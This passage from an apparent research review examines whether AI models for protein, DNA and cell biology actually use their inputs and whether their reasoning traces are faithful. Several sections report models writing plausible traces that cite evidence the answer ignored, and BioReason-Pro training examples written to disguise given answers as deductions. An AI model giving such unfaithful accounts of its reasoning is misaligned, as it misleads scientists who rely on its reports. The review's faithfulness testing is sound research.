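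The version trained with reinforcement learning gave the change as T to C for all 145 mutations, even when the DNA was shuffled. Only 111 of the mutations were single-letter substitutions, and T to C was correct for 7.2% of those. The version trained only by imitation did vary its answer with the DNA, but it was right just 3.6% of the time, less often than the constant answer of T to C.

The traces also gave a position for the mutation on the chromosome. The prompt doesn't contain that position, only the chromosome's number and a short stretch of sequence. The model had presumably learned from its training examples that a trace should include a position.

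In BioReason-Pro, the disagreement is between the trace and the answer. The researchers looked at conflicts in which only the InterPro entries came from protein B, and picked out 53 where one of those entries implied a function that protein A lacked. All 53 traces cited that entry, and 23 also described the function in words that were not part of any entry's name. None of the 53 final answers included the GO term for that function.

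The trace reflected the InterPro entries, while the answer followed GO-GPT. A human curator given the same contradictory file might also have mentioned both sources, but would probably have pointed out the contradiction. The researchers found these cases by searching for fixed phrases, so they could have missed cases worded differently. They also did not measure how often the trace and answer conflict when all the inputs come from one protein.

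These results also weaken the case that Arc Institute made from its attention maps. Replacing every residue's embedding leaves average performance unchanged, so high attention on the right residues is weak evidence that the model uses them. Those residues may still have mattered for the two proteins in the maps, but nobody has tested this by altering them and rerunning the model.

### Four models that depend on their data

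The same tests gave very different results for the other models. When Fang and colleagues shuffled the DNA, ChatNT's accuracy at finding one type of splice site fell from 0.988 to 0.502, where chance is 0.5. When the evidence conflicted, Prot2Text-V2 followed the sequence rather than the protein's name in 97.0% of cases, and CellWhisperer followed the cell's embedding rather than a list of another cell's genes in 96.1%. Cell2Sentence-Scale also followed its gene list rather than a description of a different cell type in 93.7%.

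The best-controlled result is for Cell2Sentence-Scale. Deleting the genes that are more active in a cell's own type than in others lowered accuracy from 0.446 to 0.127, while deleting the same number of other genes with similar activity left it at 0.446. The larger version of the model also depended more on the distinctive genes than the smaller one did. By contrast, reinforcement learning made BioReason and BioReason-Pro more accurate without making them depend more on the embeddings, and accuracy was not consistently linked to this dependence across 42 BioReason checkpoints.

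Some of these models had little besides the sequence embedding to base their answers on. ChatNT's question contains no clue about the sequence, so the model can only use the embedding or guess. Prot2Text-V2's training replaced the protein's name with "unknown" 80% of the time and, separately, did the same with the taxon. BioReason and BioReason-Pro, by contrast, always had text that predicted the answer. On BioReason's original test questions, always answering with the gene's most common disease is right 93.2% of the time.

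This suggests hiding the text during part of training so that a model has to learn to use the embedding. Fang and colleagues present the pattern only as an observation, because the six models also differ in design, size, data and task. They did not run the obvious experiment of retraining BioReason-Pro with GO-GPT's terms sometimes missing.

A model whose answers depend on the data may still explain them poorly. The researchers asked Cell2Sentence-Scale to name a cell's type and then list the genes that supported its answer. Across 2,000 cells, only 10.6% of the listed genes were distinctive of the true type, fewer than the 16.2% expected from picking genes at random. Between 63% and 85% of the listed genes, depending on the dataset, were for parts of the ribosome, which nearly every cell needs to make proteins. Among the first five genes listed, 21.6% were distinctive of the true type. Asking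 for the list also lowered the model's accuracy at naming cell types from 0.45 to 0.41.

The first few genes tended to fit the model's answer, whether or not it was right. When the model named the wrong cell type, 24.2% of these genes were distinctive of that wrong type, compared with 9.9% at random. A biologist who checked the first genes against a reference would find some support for the wrong answer.

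### How much the study can bear

When shuffling a sequence lowers accuracy, the result is hard to interpret because the model may be reacting to an unnatural input. This is less of a concern for the BioReason results, since an unnatural input can't easily explain why accuracy stays the same. The problem is more serious for ChatNT, where a shuffled sequence usually has no splice site and "no" may have become the right answer. The tests with conflicting evidence avoid the problem by using natural inputs, though in combinations that no real protein would produce.

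A bigger concern is that Fang and colleagues did not test the original BioReason. Fallahpour and colleagues announced that their checkpoints were public, but Fang and colleagues report that the original study released none. They instead tested versions trained by Fesser and colleagues, and the two papers share four authors. The main version has a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, whereas BioReason's builders reported 98.3% accuracy for one with four billion. The 42 checkpoints include both sizes, which reduces the concern, but the original model might still behave differently. Fang and colleagues did test the version of BioReason-Pro that its builders released.

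Of the 1,449 disease questions, 1,159 were training examples. A model may have memorised the answers from the text of these questions, which would hide any use it makes of DNA on new ones. The 91 recent proteins guard against this for BioReason-Pro, but not for BioReason.

The conclusion about BioReason-Pro is therefore firmer. On these tasks, its answers depend very little on the ESM3 embedding and almost entirely on GO-GPT. For BioReason, the tests show that a model can score well on a disease benchmark while ignoring DNA, but they can't show how the original model would use DNA in a task that required it.

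Neither model's builders appear to have replied publicly. Arc Institute presented the ESM3 embedding as an efficient way to pass on what ESM3 had learned from millions of proteins. Arc could answer the study by showing a group of proteins for which replacing the embedding makes BioReason-Pro's predictions worse. A good group to test first would be proteins that GO-GPT gets wrong.

### Teaching the model to name the mutation

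Fang and colleagues also tried to repair BioReason. The example traces already named the mutated letter in most cases, but that was one detail in about 2,200 characters of text. They replaced the whole trace with one line that gave the position of the edit in the sequence, the original letter and the new one, followed by the disease. They then made errors on those details expensive:

loss = (loss on the full response) + 5 × (loss on the mutation and the disease)

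A control model kept the original traces and had the extra weight only on the disease. The table shows the share of 145 held-out questions that each model got right, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Mutation, real DNA | Mutation, shuffled DNA | Disease, real DNA | Disease, shuffled DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.901 | 0.899 |
| One line, 257 letters of DNA | 0.671 | 0.122 | 0.970 | 0.949 |
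| One line, 2,048 letters of DNA | 0.531 | 0.099 | 0.984 | 0.956 |

The first part of the remedy worked, since the model now needed the real DNA to name the mutation. But shuffling the DNA lowered its accuracy on diseases by only two or three percentage points, so it was still identifying the disease mostly from the text.

The DNA could add little, because a program given only the gene's name could predict 91.7% of the diseases. Even perfect knowledge of the mutation could improve on that by only about eight percentage points.

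Much of the improvement in naming mutations also came from memory. The held-out questions covered new pathways, but 135 of the 145 used DNA sequences that had appeared in training with other text. The researchers pooled these questions with a validation set to find 72 with unfamiliar sequences. On those, the two models named the mutation correctly 14.8% and 10.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for always answering "T to C".

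The table also shows that the models that wrote one line predicted diseases more accurately than the control that wrote a full trace, even when their DNA was shuffled. The builders had not tested whether BioReason needed its traces, and this comparison is the closest anyone has come to doing so. It suggests that a long argument from mutation to disease is unnecessary for this benchmark. It doesn't show that traces do harm, because there were so few questions and results varied somewhat between training runs.

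Fang and colleagues suggest next using reinforcement learning to reward a model for responding correctly when its biological inputs change. This would reward the connection between evidence and answer, which their one-line target did not change.

### Models that cite the output of tools

Another approach is to turn the evidence into text before the model receives it. Either the model or a person runs standard programs on the protein, and the model reasons from the programs' reports. A biologist can read those reports too, which she can't do with an embedding.

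Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, SeqStudio, in *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching*. It gives a language model the results of BLAST, which finds similar sequences, along with InterPro domains, similar three-dimensional structures, predictions of which parts of the protein cross a membrane, and the output of expert-written annotation rules. Tags in the finished report link its statements to particular results.

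Liu and colleagues added the tools in stages to measure how much each contributed. They compared the output with Swiss-Prot, the expert-curated part of UniProt, and counted partly correct entries as matches. With only the amino acid sequence, the language model matched 4.5% of the enzyme entries and 0.8% of the pathway entries. With all the tools, it matched 80.3% and 89.4%. For pathways, BLAST alone reached 25.5% and the rules alone 54.1%, but together they reached 77.6%.

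SeqStudio's answers therefore depend heavily on its evidence, unlike BioReason's. This dependence is less impressive because the expert rules and InterPro entries already contain much of what a curator would conclude. InterPro results alone matched 93.0% of protein families, and adding BLAST and the rules raised this only to 93.4%.

SeqStudio did better than its tools in a test with decoys. Rhodopsins are light-sensitive proteins that cross the membrane seven times. Liu and colleagues mixed 1,209 real rhodopsins with 1,600 fakes made by joining random pieces of real ones. Each fake resembled a rhodopsin locally but lacked the complete structure. InterPro's program accepted 61.5% of the fakes. BLAST accepted only 13.3%, but it found fewer than half of the real proteins. SeqStudio accepted 13.8% of the fakes and found 88.4% of the real proteins.

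In one case, the model rejected a fake, and its report gave the reason that the seventh membrane crossing lacked the site that holds the light-sensitive molecule. This is close to an evidence conflict, since similarity suggested one answer and the overall structure another. But the test compared whole systems, so it doesn't establish that the stated reason produced the rejection. A direct check would have been to remove the membrane prediction from that prompt and run the model again.

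Liu and colleagues also examined four proteins for which the tools returned different kinds of information. For one protein, the BLAST results concerned transport within the cell, while the structural matches pointed to a protein-cutting enzyme. SeqStudio chose the enzyme. They describe these cases as qualitative examples, not a controlled test.

A report can also go beyond the evidence it cites. For Cas9, the DNA-cutting protein used in gene editing, InterPro listed five domains. SeqStudio added which domain cuts which strand of DNA and what triggers the cut. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reasoning from the evidence, because the language model failed to identify Cas9 from its sequence alone. But Cas9 is among the best-studied proteins, so once the tools had in effect identified it, the model could have recalled the mechanism from its training text, as Qwen3 could have done for eEFSec.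 The explanation is correct, but a link to the InterPro results wouldn't show where it came from.

Smaller models can learn to run the tools themselves. PFUA, a system from 2026, gave language models access to bioinformatics programs and improved their analysis of protein function. According to Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ProtAgent*, its best results came from large online models, while a smaller model stopped improving when training rewarded only the final answer. Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded each step. A first successful call to a new tool earned 0.25 points, for example, and repeating an action lost 0.30. Each action's credit was

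G = (its own reward) + (the rewards of all later steps)

The alternative was to give every action in an attempt the same total, as in BioReason-Pro's training. Averaged over three training runs, the model succeeded on 61.4% of questions when each step received its own credit and on 42.7% when all steps received the same total. The finished eight-billion-parameter model scored 61.0%, about the same as GPT-5.5 with the same tools.

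An answer counts as successful here if it contains more than half of the words in the reference annotation. Wang and colleagues state that this doesn't establish that the answer is biologically correct or fully grounded in the evidence. Their step rewards encourage a model to gather evidence, which is not the same as basing the answer on it. An optional reward compares the answer with what the tools returned in the same attempt, which is closer to what a biologist would want.

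Two other designs tie statements to particular parts of a protein. *GOAgent* has a task that requires the model to assign each GO term to a specific region. It is less accurate than the best dedicated models, and its developers emphasise that users can audit its reasoning. SciReasoner, described in *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), represents a protein's shape as a string of tokens, so a reader can trace a claim back to part of that string.

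These links make it easier to catch invented evidence, but they don't ensure that the evidence decided the answer. BioReason-Pro also had its InterPro entries as readable text, and it cited the relevant one in all 53 conflicts that Fang and colleagues examined, yet its answers followed GO-GPT. The same swap would be simple to run on a system like SeqStudio, by giving it one protein's BLAST results and another's domains and checking whether its answer follows the result it cites.

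## What biologists judge when they assess a model's reasoning

Fang and colleagues swapped inputs and found that BioReason-Pro's answers almost always follow GO-GPT's suggestions. Molecular biologists who read the model's output gave it high scores. These findings are compatible because the biologists judged whether the text was correct, detailed and well argued. Nobody asked them what had produced the answer, and they could not have learned that from the text.

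### How biologists rated BioReason-Pro

Arc Institute asked molecular biologists to assess the model's output for 192 proteins picked at random from the test set. Some raters belonged to the BioReason team, so the published results cover only the 162 proteins that 27 people outside the team rated. In its announcement, Arc Institute calls these 27 "colleagues", so some may have known the developers.

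For each protein, a rater saw a dossier labelled "Ground Truth", which contained UniProt's description of the protein's function, its GO terms, InterPro domains, known partners, organism and location in the cell. Next to it were two outputs from BioReason-Pro, one from the version trained only by imitation and one from the version then trained with reinforcement learning. The raters didn't know which version had produced which output, but the label showed them which text was the database entry, so the comparison with UniProt was not blind.

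Biologists rated each output on a five-level scale, from "significantly falls short" of the dossier to "significantly exceeds" it. The middle level meant the output held essentially the same information as the dossier. The imitation-only version matched or exceeded the dossier for 79% of proteins, and the later version for 73%.

In the preprint's abstract, Arc Institute says experts "preferred" the model's annotations to UniProt's in 79% of cases. That is wrong, because the figure includes ties. A model that tied with UniProt on every entry would score 100%. The abstract also omits that the figure belongs to the earlier version.

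The scale also favours longer texts. An output "exceeds" the dossier if it adds some correct details. A UniProt description can be a single sentence, while BioReason-Pro writes several paragraphs, which gives it many chances to add something true. It also has more chances to make a mistake, which raters could catch by consulting the literature, so length alone can't explain the result.

With 162 proteins, the usual 95% margin of error on the 79% is

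1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 162) ≈ 0.06

so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 73% to 85%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because there were about six proteins for every rater, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The gap between the two versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). Arc Institute concludes that reinforcement learning did not significantly reduce the quality of the reasoning, but a study of this size could easily miss a real drop of six percentage points.

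Other measures ranked the two versions the opposite way:

| Measure | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Matched or exceeded UniProt, according to biologists | 79% | 73% |
| Average score from biologists, out of 10 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Average score from GPT-5.1, out of 10 | 7.65 | 8.03 |
| Accuracy of GO terms (weighted F) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The biologists gave higher scores to the imitation-only version, although it was slightly less accurate and, in a separate test, invented domains for short peptides. Their other answers suggest that they preferred it mainly for its mechanistic depth, while those who preferred the later version did so mainly because it made fewer false claims. The imitation-only version's errors included misidentified enzymes and pathways running in the wrong direction. Detailed mechanisms seem to impress readers, but they also give the model more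 opportunities to make mistakes.

### What the reasoning score measured

Arc Institute reports seven scores for each output. Three rate how correct the output is about the protein's function, process and location. The other four rate its reasoning, its freedom from invented claims, its mechanistic depth and the plausibility of the predicted partners.

To score reasoning, raters considered whether the trace was logically structured and whether it managed to "correctly attribute conclusions to specific domains, interactions, or other evidence". A biologist can judge this well. If a trace for the soil bacterium's protein attributes DNA binding to a helix-turn-helix, she can check whether the protein has one and whether such domains bind DNA.

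However, the dossier didn't include the list of terms that GO-GPT had suggested to the model. A rater who saw a good argument from domain to function couldn't tell that the prompt already contained the function. A model could therefore copy its answer from the prompt, then write a sound argument for it, and still get a perfect reasoning score.

The scores for reasoning, depth and freedom from invention also rose and fell together. Arc Institute takes this to mean that well-supported reasoning tends to come with less invention and more insight. The pattern could also come from a halo effect, in which a rater forms one overall impression and repeats it on every scale. Having different people score each quality would help separate these explanations.

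BioReason-Pro's traces are especially hard to judge by reading because it learned from examples that hid where their conclusions came from. GPT-5 wrote these examples and had been given each protein's function beforehand. Its instructions were to write a report that "simulates the process of genuine scientific discovery", avoid phrases such as "the data confirms", treat the GO terms it had received as conclusions it had deduced independently, and present known interaction partners as hypotheses.

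One of the two worked examples in those instructions concerns a mouse protein that converts iron from one chemical form to another. The protein's record lists ten ribosomal proteins as partners but doesn't explain why an iron-processing enzyme would interact with them. According to the sample answer, the enzyme passes iron directly to the machinery that assembles ribosomes. This might be true, but the only support for it in the record is the list of partners it was meant to explain. A biologist who read only the sample answer would think that the writer had predicted the partners from the mechanism.

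The study offers some evidence about what biologists want from an explanation. Of all the scores, mechanistic depth and reasoning were the most closely related to which output a rater preferred. But the raters compared two texts with the accepted answer in front of them. Our biologist has an unstudied protein and no accepted answer, so she may care more about which claims she can check and which experiment to run first. The study also didn't recruit its raters as database curators, although one question asked them to compare the output with what a trained curator would write. Interviews with curators and with people annotating unknown proteins would better show what they need.

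### SciReasoner's stricter scoring

*Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* reports a similar pilot. Experts compared reasoning traces from SciReasoner, the paper's model, with those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model, without knowing which model had produced which. The cases covered protein function, crystal properties and the planning of chemical syntheses. The experts rated SciReasoner's trace as better or equally good in 98% of 177 judgements. Only 4% were ties, so it is fair to say they preferred SciReasoner's traces.

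The scoring rules were stricter than Arc Institute's and left less room for a general impression. Experts marked each error as minor, major or critical, where critical meant an invented entity, and a table converted the counts into a score. On each scale, a trace with one minor error got 9, a trace with one major error got 5, and a trace with a critical error got at most 3. One scale covered only whether the residues, motifs and other items cited in the trace were present in the input, separately from whether the science was plausible.

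But the experts again had the correct answer, and another scale measured whether the model's conclusion fell in the right area. In one sample case, the protein was a human one that slows the cell cycle. One model predicted mostly cell-cycle terms and scored 0.967 for accuracy, while the other classified it as a transcription factor and scored 0.209. Any expert with the fact sheet would prefer the first model's trace, regardless of how that model reached its answer. The 98% may therefore largely reflect SciReasoner's greater accuracy. Comparing only pairs in which both models gave the same answer would show how much the experts valued the reasoning itself.

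SciReasoner's developers conclude that the ratings reflect "faithful, verifiable scientific reasoning". The ratings support "verifiable", because the experts checked cited evidence against the input, but none of the five scales tests faithfulness. A separate experiment bears more directly on faithfulness. When the developers removed the structural data from the input, accuracy fell and the traces relied on other evidence. This shows that the structural data affected the output, but not that any particular sentence in a trace gives the real reason for an answer.

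### Checking the answer key

An expert can also check the reference explanations that researchers use to score a model. *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark on how cells respond to a drug or a genetic change. For each question, a model has to predict whether a gene's activity rises, falls or stays the same, and give a chain of interactions that explains why. The researchers score the chain against a reference drawn from databases of known interactions.

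A biologist checked 160 of these references against the literature and judged 58.1% supported, 38.8% uncertain and 3.1% unsupported. There was less evidence for entire chains, and for the exact cell type in the question, than for single interactions. These are one person's judgments of the benchmark's answer key, not of any model's explanations. A model can therefore match the reference perfectly and still give a mechanism that an expert considers uncertain.

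The way the researchers chose the references adds to this uncertainty. They gave each activating interaction a value of +1 and each inhibiting one a value of −1, then multiplied along the chain. Suppose gene A activates B, and B inhibits C. Turning A down should then raise C:

(−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1

If A also activates D, and D activates C, turning A down should lower C:

(−1) × (+1) × (+1) = −1

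The benchmark keeps only chains that match the experimental result. It keeps the route through B if C went up and the route through D if C went down. Every interaction in the chosen chain may be real, but the cell could have used another route. Like GPT-5's traces, these reference chains explain an outcome that was already known.

The benchmark also shows that a correct-looking mechanism can be only weakly connected to the answer. Qwen3-4B, a general model not specially trained for this task, received candidate pathways in its prompt. On 52.6% of questions, it gave a wrong answer with a chain that matched the reference closely enough to count as correct. When the researchers' own model had been through imitation training and had no pathways to consult, it gave the right answer on 46.0% of questions with a chain that didn't match. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of those chains may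 have been valid alternatives that the reference left out.

The researchers reviewed the models' own explanations using fixed rules instead of an expert. For each of 160 questions, they reviewed five model-written explanations and one that they had deliberately corrupted. The corrupted explanations were still coherent in form but were rated as having little biological support, so the ratings did not depend only on tidy structure. The biologists who rated BioReason-Pro and SciReasoner saw no planted errors of this kind, so we don't know how many they would have caught.

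### Comparing a model with curators' records

Liu and colleagues could test SeqStudio on all of Swiss-Prot, instead of a few hundred proteins, because curators had already recorded their conclusions in the database. More than 91% of the fields SeqStudio filled in were consistent with the curators' records, but that figure includes partly correct fields, so a curator might have accepted fewer than 91% unchanged.

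SeqStudio also reports its confidence in each annotation, and Liu and colleagues propose using this to decide what curators need to check. With a cutoff of 0.8, the system keeps 96.4% of its annotations, and 92% of those agree with Swiss-Prot. A curator who reviewed only the low-confidence annotations would miss the other 8%, so she should also review a random sample of the confident ones.

### Why agreement with known biology can mislead

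Developers often support an explanation by showing that it matches established biology. P-NET's highest-ranked genes included known drivers of prostate cancer, and GO-GPT tended to give more attention to residues known to touch DNA than to others. This is a reasonable first check, since a model whose explanations never matched known biology would probably have learned something irrelevant. But a match is weak evidence if the model has learned to write sensible explanations for any answer.

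Some invented numbers show why. Suppose our biologist thinks it equally likely that BioReason-Pro used her protein's sequence or copied GO-GPT's suggestion. She then reads a sensible trace. If the model writes one 95% of the time when it uses the sequence and 90% of the time when it copies, the probability that it used the sequence becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Reading the trace has told her almost nothing about this question. Now suppose she replaces the protein's embedding and the answer changes. If that would happen 80% of the time with a model that uses the sequence and 5% of the time with one that copies, the probability becomes

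0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

A better-written trace wouldn't help her if the model could write it equally well in both situations.

Raters who judge a model by whether they agree with it can also reward it for repeating outdated knowledge. BioReason-Pro described BRINP2 as a protein that represses genes in the nucleus, which matches its training data. It missed the more recent discovery that cells also cut BRINP2 to make a small hormone, BRP. A rater who knew only the older record would have seen no problem. When Arc Institute gave the model the 12-amino-acid hormone by itself, the model again predicted a role in gene regulation and did not mention appetite, which the hormone affects.

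Disagreement with the literature is just as hard to interpret. BioReason-Pro treated GLP-1, a hormone that increases insulin secretion, as its relative glucagon and wrongly predicted that it would reduce insulin secretion. The model's prediction for CFAP61 also contradicted databases, which list the protein as an enzyme, but experiments support the prediction. The splicing network of Liao and colleagues detected G-poor stretches that were new to the researchers, and experiments confirmed the effect of these stretches. A reviewer who rejected every explanation that disagreed with the literature would have caught the GLP-1 error but also rejected the two explanations that experiments support.

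A coherent explanation can also be wrong. Laboratory tests had shown that the two AI-designed proteins in Arc Institute's organism-label test block Cas9. BioReason-Pro described one of them as a viral protein that binds the proteins packing a bacterium's DNA. Arc Institute calls this prediction "biologically coherent" because some viral proteins do act on their hosts in such ways. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it does not match the protein's known function.

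Testing a model on recent discoveries reduces the problem but may not remove it. Liu and colleagues tried SeqStudio on 1,057 proteins that Swiss-Prot added in 2025. It did about as well on protein structure and location as it had on the whole database, and somewhat worse on protein family (84.6% against roughly 90%). They point out that a new database entry may describe something already in the scientific literature, so the language model could have learned it in training. A safer test would use results that were unpublished when the model was trained.

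### What other readers could and could not tell

Anyone may find it difficult to identify causes by reading a trace. Two studies from 2025 tested this with readers who were not recruited as biologists.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked people which step in a reasoning trace had influenced a later step. The researchers had determined the right answers by altering earlier steps and measuring how the later step changed. Readers were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where readers largely agreed, the majority choice was right only 42% of the time. Agreement between readers is therefore weak evidence that they have understood how the model used its text.

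A biologist might do better on a trace about proteins, since she knows which facts bear on which conclusions. But that knowledge is about proteins rather than the model, so it could also mislead her. A helix-turn-helix is a reason to expect DNA binding, so she will naturally read a sentence about one in the trace as the cause of the model's answer, which would usually be wrong for BioReason-Pro.

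In the other study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained language models on four kinds of trace: the original traces of DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces generated by an algorithm. They also asked 100 people to rate how interpretable each kind was. Training on R1's original traces gave the best performance, but people rated them the least interpretable.

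The traces that help a model most may therefore not be the ones people find clearest. This gives developers a reason to let a model reason in whatever form works and to give users a separate, clear summary. That summary would be a post-hoc explanation and would need the same faithfulness tests as any other. The study used general question answering, so the result may not hold in biology.

### Which questions need an experiment

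An expert can answer several useful questions by reading a model's reasoning trace, but answering questions about causes requires changing the model's input or the text of the trace, or experimenting on the protein itself.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the cited evidence in the input? | Compare each domain, partner and residue in the trace with the prompt |
| Are the biological statements true? | Check them against the literature and databases |
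| Do the steps support the conclusion, and does the final answer match it? | Read the trace and the answer together |
| Is the proposed mechanism worth testing? | Use expert judgement, preferably from more than one person |
| Did the cited evidence affect the answer? | Replace it with evidence from another protein and rerun the model |
| Did anything the trace omits affect the answer? | Replace the other inputs one at a time, including the organism |
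| Did the written reasoning affect the answer? | Shorten or replace the trace and let the model answer again |
| Does the protein really work this way? | Run a laboratory experiment |

For the soil bacterium's protein, our biologist could proceed as follows:

1. Save everything the model received, including GO-GPT's suggestions, because she can't judge what the trace omits without it.
2. Write down her own prediction and reasons before reading the trace, so that a fluent argument doesn't shape them.
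3. Check the trace against the prompt and the literature, marking each statement as supported, uncertain or false. She should also confirm that the final list of GO terms includes DNA binding.
4. Run the unchanged prompt a few times. If the answer varies by itself, a change after one swap means little.
5. Find a related protein that doesn't bind DNA, and swap its GO-GPT terms, InterPro entries and embedding into the prompt, first one at a time and then together. The joint swaps matter because two inputs may carry the same information.
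6. If the answer follows only GO-GPT's terms, treat it as GO-GPT's prediction and trust it only as far as GO-GPT's record on similar proteins allows. The trace may still suggest a good experiment.
7. Mutate the residues that should grip the DNA and test in the laboratory whether the protein still binds.

Most laboratories won't have time to run the swaps on every protein. They could test a few dozen proteins of the kind they study, learn which inputs the model usually follows, and repeat the test when the model changes. Biologists are essential because it takes expert knowledge to choose a related protein that differs in DNA binding but little else.

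Future studies of how well experts judge reasoning could improve on the existing ones with modest extra effort. Researchers could hide the accepted answer, mix in traces with planted errors, and include pairs of traces that reach the same answer from different evidence. At least two people should rate each case, and the results should list wins, ties and losses separately. If the researchers also ran the input swaps on the same proteins, they could find out whether experts give higher scores to traces whose cited evidence affected the answer.

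## Does a true account of the model tell us about biology?

Suppose our biologist has run every swap and knows which residues in her protein's sequence led the model to answer "DNA binding". She has a faithful account of the model, but she doesn't yet know whether those residues bind DNA in a living cell. Oh and Jin argue that she can't find out just by making the model more accurate or the explanation more faithful.

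### What the two checks leave out

They write the problem as a chain:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the natural process, h is the model and g is the explanation. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. If the model is reliable (h matches f's outcomes), researchers have a reason to believe its predictions.
2. If the explanation is faithful (g matches h), they know what the model computes.
3. A biologist who wants a mechanism needs something else, a justified claim about how the natural process is organised.
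4. The reliability check uses only the outcomes of that process, and the faithfulness check uses only the model. Neither uses the organisation of the process itself.
5. Two models can therefore do equally well on both checks even if only one works as nature does, and no way of combining the results will show which one it is.

### Two genes that rise together

Suppose a cell divides when gene A is active. Gene B has no effect on division, but a third gene switches on both A and B, so in ordinary cells they are always active or inactive together. A research team trains two models to predict division, one using only A and the other using only B.

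| Cell | A | B | Prediction of the A model | Prediction of the B model | What the cell does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, genes active | 1 | 1 | Divides | Divides | Divides |
| Ordinary, genes silent | 0 | 0 | Rests | Rests | Rests |
| A knocked out | 0 | 1 | Rests | Divides | Rests |
| B knocked out | 1 | 0 | Divides | Rests | Divides |

Both models give the right output for every ordinary cell. Each has a faithful explanation, "the output depends on A" or "the output depends on B", which the biologist can confirm by changing that gene's value in the input. But she would be wrong to conclude from the B model that gene B drives division.

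More data of the same kind won't help her. If she starts out thinking A and B are equally likely to be the cause, every ordinary cell fits both explanations equally well, so the odds are still even after a million cells. One cell with A disabled and B intact would let her tell which is the cause.

Oh and Jin cite a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues found that networks detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label the body's left or right side. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch, so the explanation that pointed to the markers was faithful. The markers were useful only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

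Testing at other hospitals exposed that shortcut. But if patient positioning correlated with diagnosis at every hospital anyone could test, testing more hospitals would never expose a model that relied on positioning. Someone would have to find or create a case where positioning doesn't track diagnosis, such as a ward that positions every patient identically. Knocking out gene A creates that kind of case in the cell example.

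Oh and Jin imagine a model that agrees with nature on every possible input. They argue that even this model would not reveal nature's structure, because different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour. A scientist who inferred nature's structure from such a model would be right only by luck, even if the two structures happened to match.

This claim seems too strong if the inputs include knockouts. Only the A model matches all four rows of the table, so perfect agreement would show that division depends on A and not on B, though not how A causes it. Oh and Jin could fairly reply that the last two rows come from experiments on cells, which they count as outside evidence. Either way, accuracy on cells that researchers have altered is better evidence about causes than accuracy on cells they have only observed. The splicing network had this advantage because it was trained on random exons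 built in the laboratory.

### Does building the explanation in help?

Oh and Jin write mainly about opaque models, so applying their argument to transparent ones is partly an inference. The two-gene example supports that inference. Its two models fit the data equally well, so they belong to the same Rashomon set. Both are simple enough to read in full, but reading them doesn't reveal which gene matters to the cell.

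A concept bottleneck model could have the concepts "A is active" and "B is active", and compute

s = w₁ × A + w₂ × B

Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same score for every ordinary cell. The biologist can read the weights and set either concept to zero, but that changes the model, not the cell.

The designer of a biologically informed network could instead leave out B's connection, so that any faithful explanation has to name A. Oh and Jin anticipate this reply and answer that the wiring is itself a claim about nature, which the designer makes before training instead of afterwards. A designer who wrongly removed A's connection would get an equally accurate network, and its explanation would name B.

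They add that such a constraint works only down to a certain level of detail. The wiring may force A's signal through a particular pathway node, but inside that node the network can still use any calculation that fits the data. A designer could specify every step by hand, but would then learn nothing about the mechanism from the model.

Built-in structure is still useful when the knowledge behind it is sound, because it prevents the model from using shortcuts the designer has ruled out. Readable models also make it easier to plan an experiment. A biologist who sees that one model uses A and another uses B knows which cells to make.

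Reasoning traces differ because they contain statements about biology as well as a supposed account of the model. A trace might include the claim that A's protein starts DNA copying. If the language model learned this from papers reporting knockouts, experiments support it. But the biologist would have to find those papers to know that, and the experiments would then be her reason to believe the claim. For an unstudied gene, there may be no such papers.

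### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which give a mechanism that could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which give the mechanism that does produce it.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds the board is segregated, although the rule lets a coin stay in a minority. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. Evidence about real people's moves was needed to suggest that they actually do, and it came many years later and was limited.

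Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". She argues that this, and not the opacity of a model, is the main limit on what we can understand with it. To make the case, she compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that detects melanoma from photographs of moles can add to our understanding, in her view, because doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer.
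- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with one form of diabetes, which suggests that it partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A third network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. The researchers who built it took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

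The two-gene example supports Sullivan on one point, since full transparency leaves the biological question open. It gives less support to her further claim that we don't need to understand these networks any better than we do. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, two philosophers whose work Oh and Jin draw on, reject that claim. They argue that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model can't be fully separated, because someone who doesn't know which features a model uses can't tell whether it succeeds for the wrong reasons. They seem to be right, since the biologist can't check the link between the B model and the cell until she knows that the model uses B.

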